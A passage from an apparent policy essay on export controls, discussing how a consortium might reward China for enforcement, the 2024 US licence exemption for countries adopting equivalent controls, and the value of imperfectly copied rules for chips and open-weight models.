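A consortium could offer a status like the MTCR's formal adherence, which a state gains by sending a letter, but the MTCR can safely give that status only because it brings so few benefits. The consortium could instead ask for evidence of enforcement first, perhaps two years of licensing figures and one penalty against a major firm, and let the status lapse unless the government keeps publishing such records. Adherents would still learn nothing about illicit buyers, so China would still depend on the tips foreign governments chose to share.

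A licence exemption that the United States created in September 2024 offers another model. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains that Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, had been vetoing additions to the Arrangement's lists since 2022, so the United States and its partners agreed on new controls among themselves. The United States now requires a licence to send the newly controlled items anywhere in the world, but waives it for countries that control the same items.

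The exemption does not cover AI chips, though it is often described as one for chip controls. The items in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), include certain chip-making tools, the technology for an advanced type of transistor, quantum computers and equipment for printing metal parts. BIS decides which countries qualify for each item. According to its *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), Italy and Britain qualified for everything on the list on the first day, while Australia qualified for quantum computers and some chip-making tools but not for metal-printing equipment. Japan, Denmark and Finland gained new entries that month, Norway joined in November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia followed on 2 December. By then 14 countries other than the United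 States qualified for at least one item.

This design is less likely than a letter to reward a government too early, because a government qualifies only after it has put a control into law. It also rewards updates, since a country that ignores a new entry gets no exemption for it. But BIS describes the test as whether a country has adopted "equivalent technical parameters", so it checks only the list. China's 2002 missile list would have qualified for solid-fuel rocket motors, where its figure matched the MTCR's, and failed for vibration test systems, where its threshold was twice as high. Li Fangwei's sales would not have affected either result.

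This may be good enough for allies, because Washington has other ways of knowing how the Netherlands treats its exporters, but it would not be enough for China. The text of the exemption, in 15 CFR 740.24, excludes no country by name, but BIS writes the table, and it reviews licence applications for these items to China with a presumption of denial. Exempting China would also give it the tools that the controls are meant to withhold.

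Smaller rewards that Washington could withdraw would suit a rival better, such as a few approved projects for each year of good figures. Washington may have less to offer than it did. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Two other bills attached to the defence package would leave diplomats with even less to offer by restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment by law.

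The exemption does not involve sharing intelligence, so it cannot help an outsider catch anyone. A consortium could start with cases that reveal no secrets, such as Li's companies, which a researcher traced through public records, or the *Jairan*, which newspapers named before it sailed. Requests based on public material would also partly answer China's complaint that American information would not stand up as evidence. The consortium would pass on secret information only when a shipment was dangerous enough to justify exposing the source, as Washington did in 2003. Beijing would get far less information than a member does, and its officials could fairly say so when a shipment slipped past them.

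### Is an imperfect copy worth having?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if determined people can evade it, because it makes evasion harder. A copied rule can also be useful despite evasion, because large companies with foreign business and compliance staff tend to follow published law, even where inspectors are few. A Chinese rule on renting computing power to foreigners would probably change what Alibaba's cloud business does, even if a shell company in Hong Kong ignored it. A rule also gives an official who wants to stop a shipment the power to do so.

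But a government can use its own rules as cover. Beijing pointed to its regulations when Washington sanctioned NORINCO in 2003, and again in 2025 over rocket-fuel chemicals. Foreign officials who accept a copied list as proof of good conduct may stop looking, as Kimpson's monitor would after learning from a false recording.

Publishing control lists did little to shield China's missile exports. American sanctions on Chinese firms rose in the years when China was publishing its lists, despite Beijing's assurances. Washington lost more by waiving sanctions in 2000 in exchange for a list that China did not publish until 2002. A consortium would lose little by welcoming a copied list if it gave nothing in return and kept investigating as before.

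The case for an imperfect rule is weaker for open-weight models than for chips. Blocking two of every three chip shipments to Iran cuts its supply by two thirds, but a single dangerous model that gets past the rule is available to everyone.
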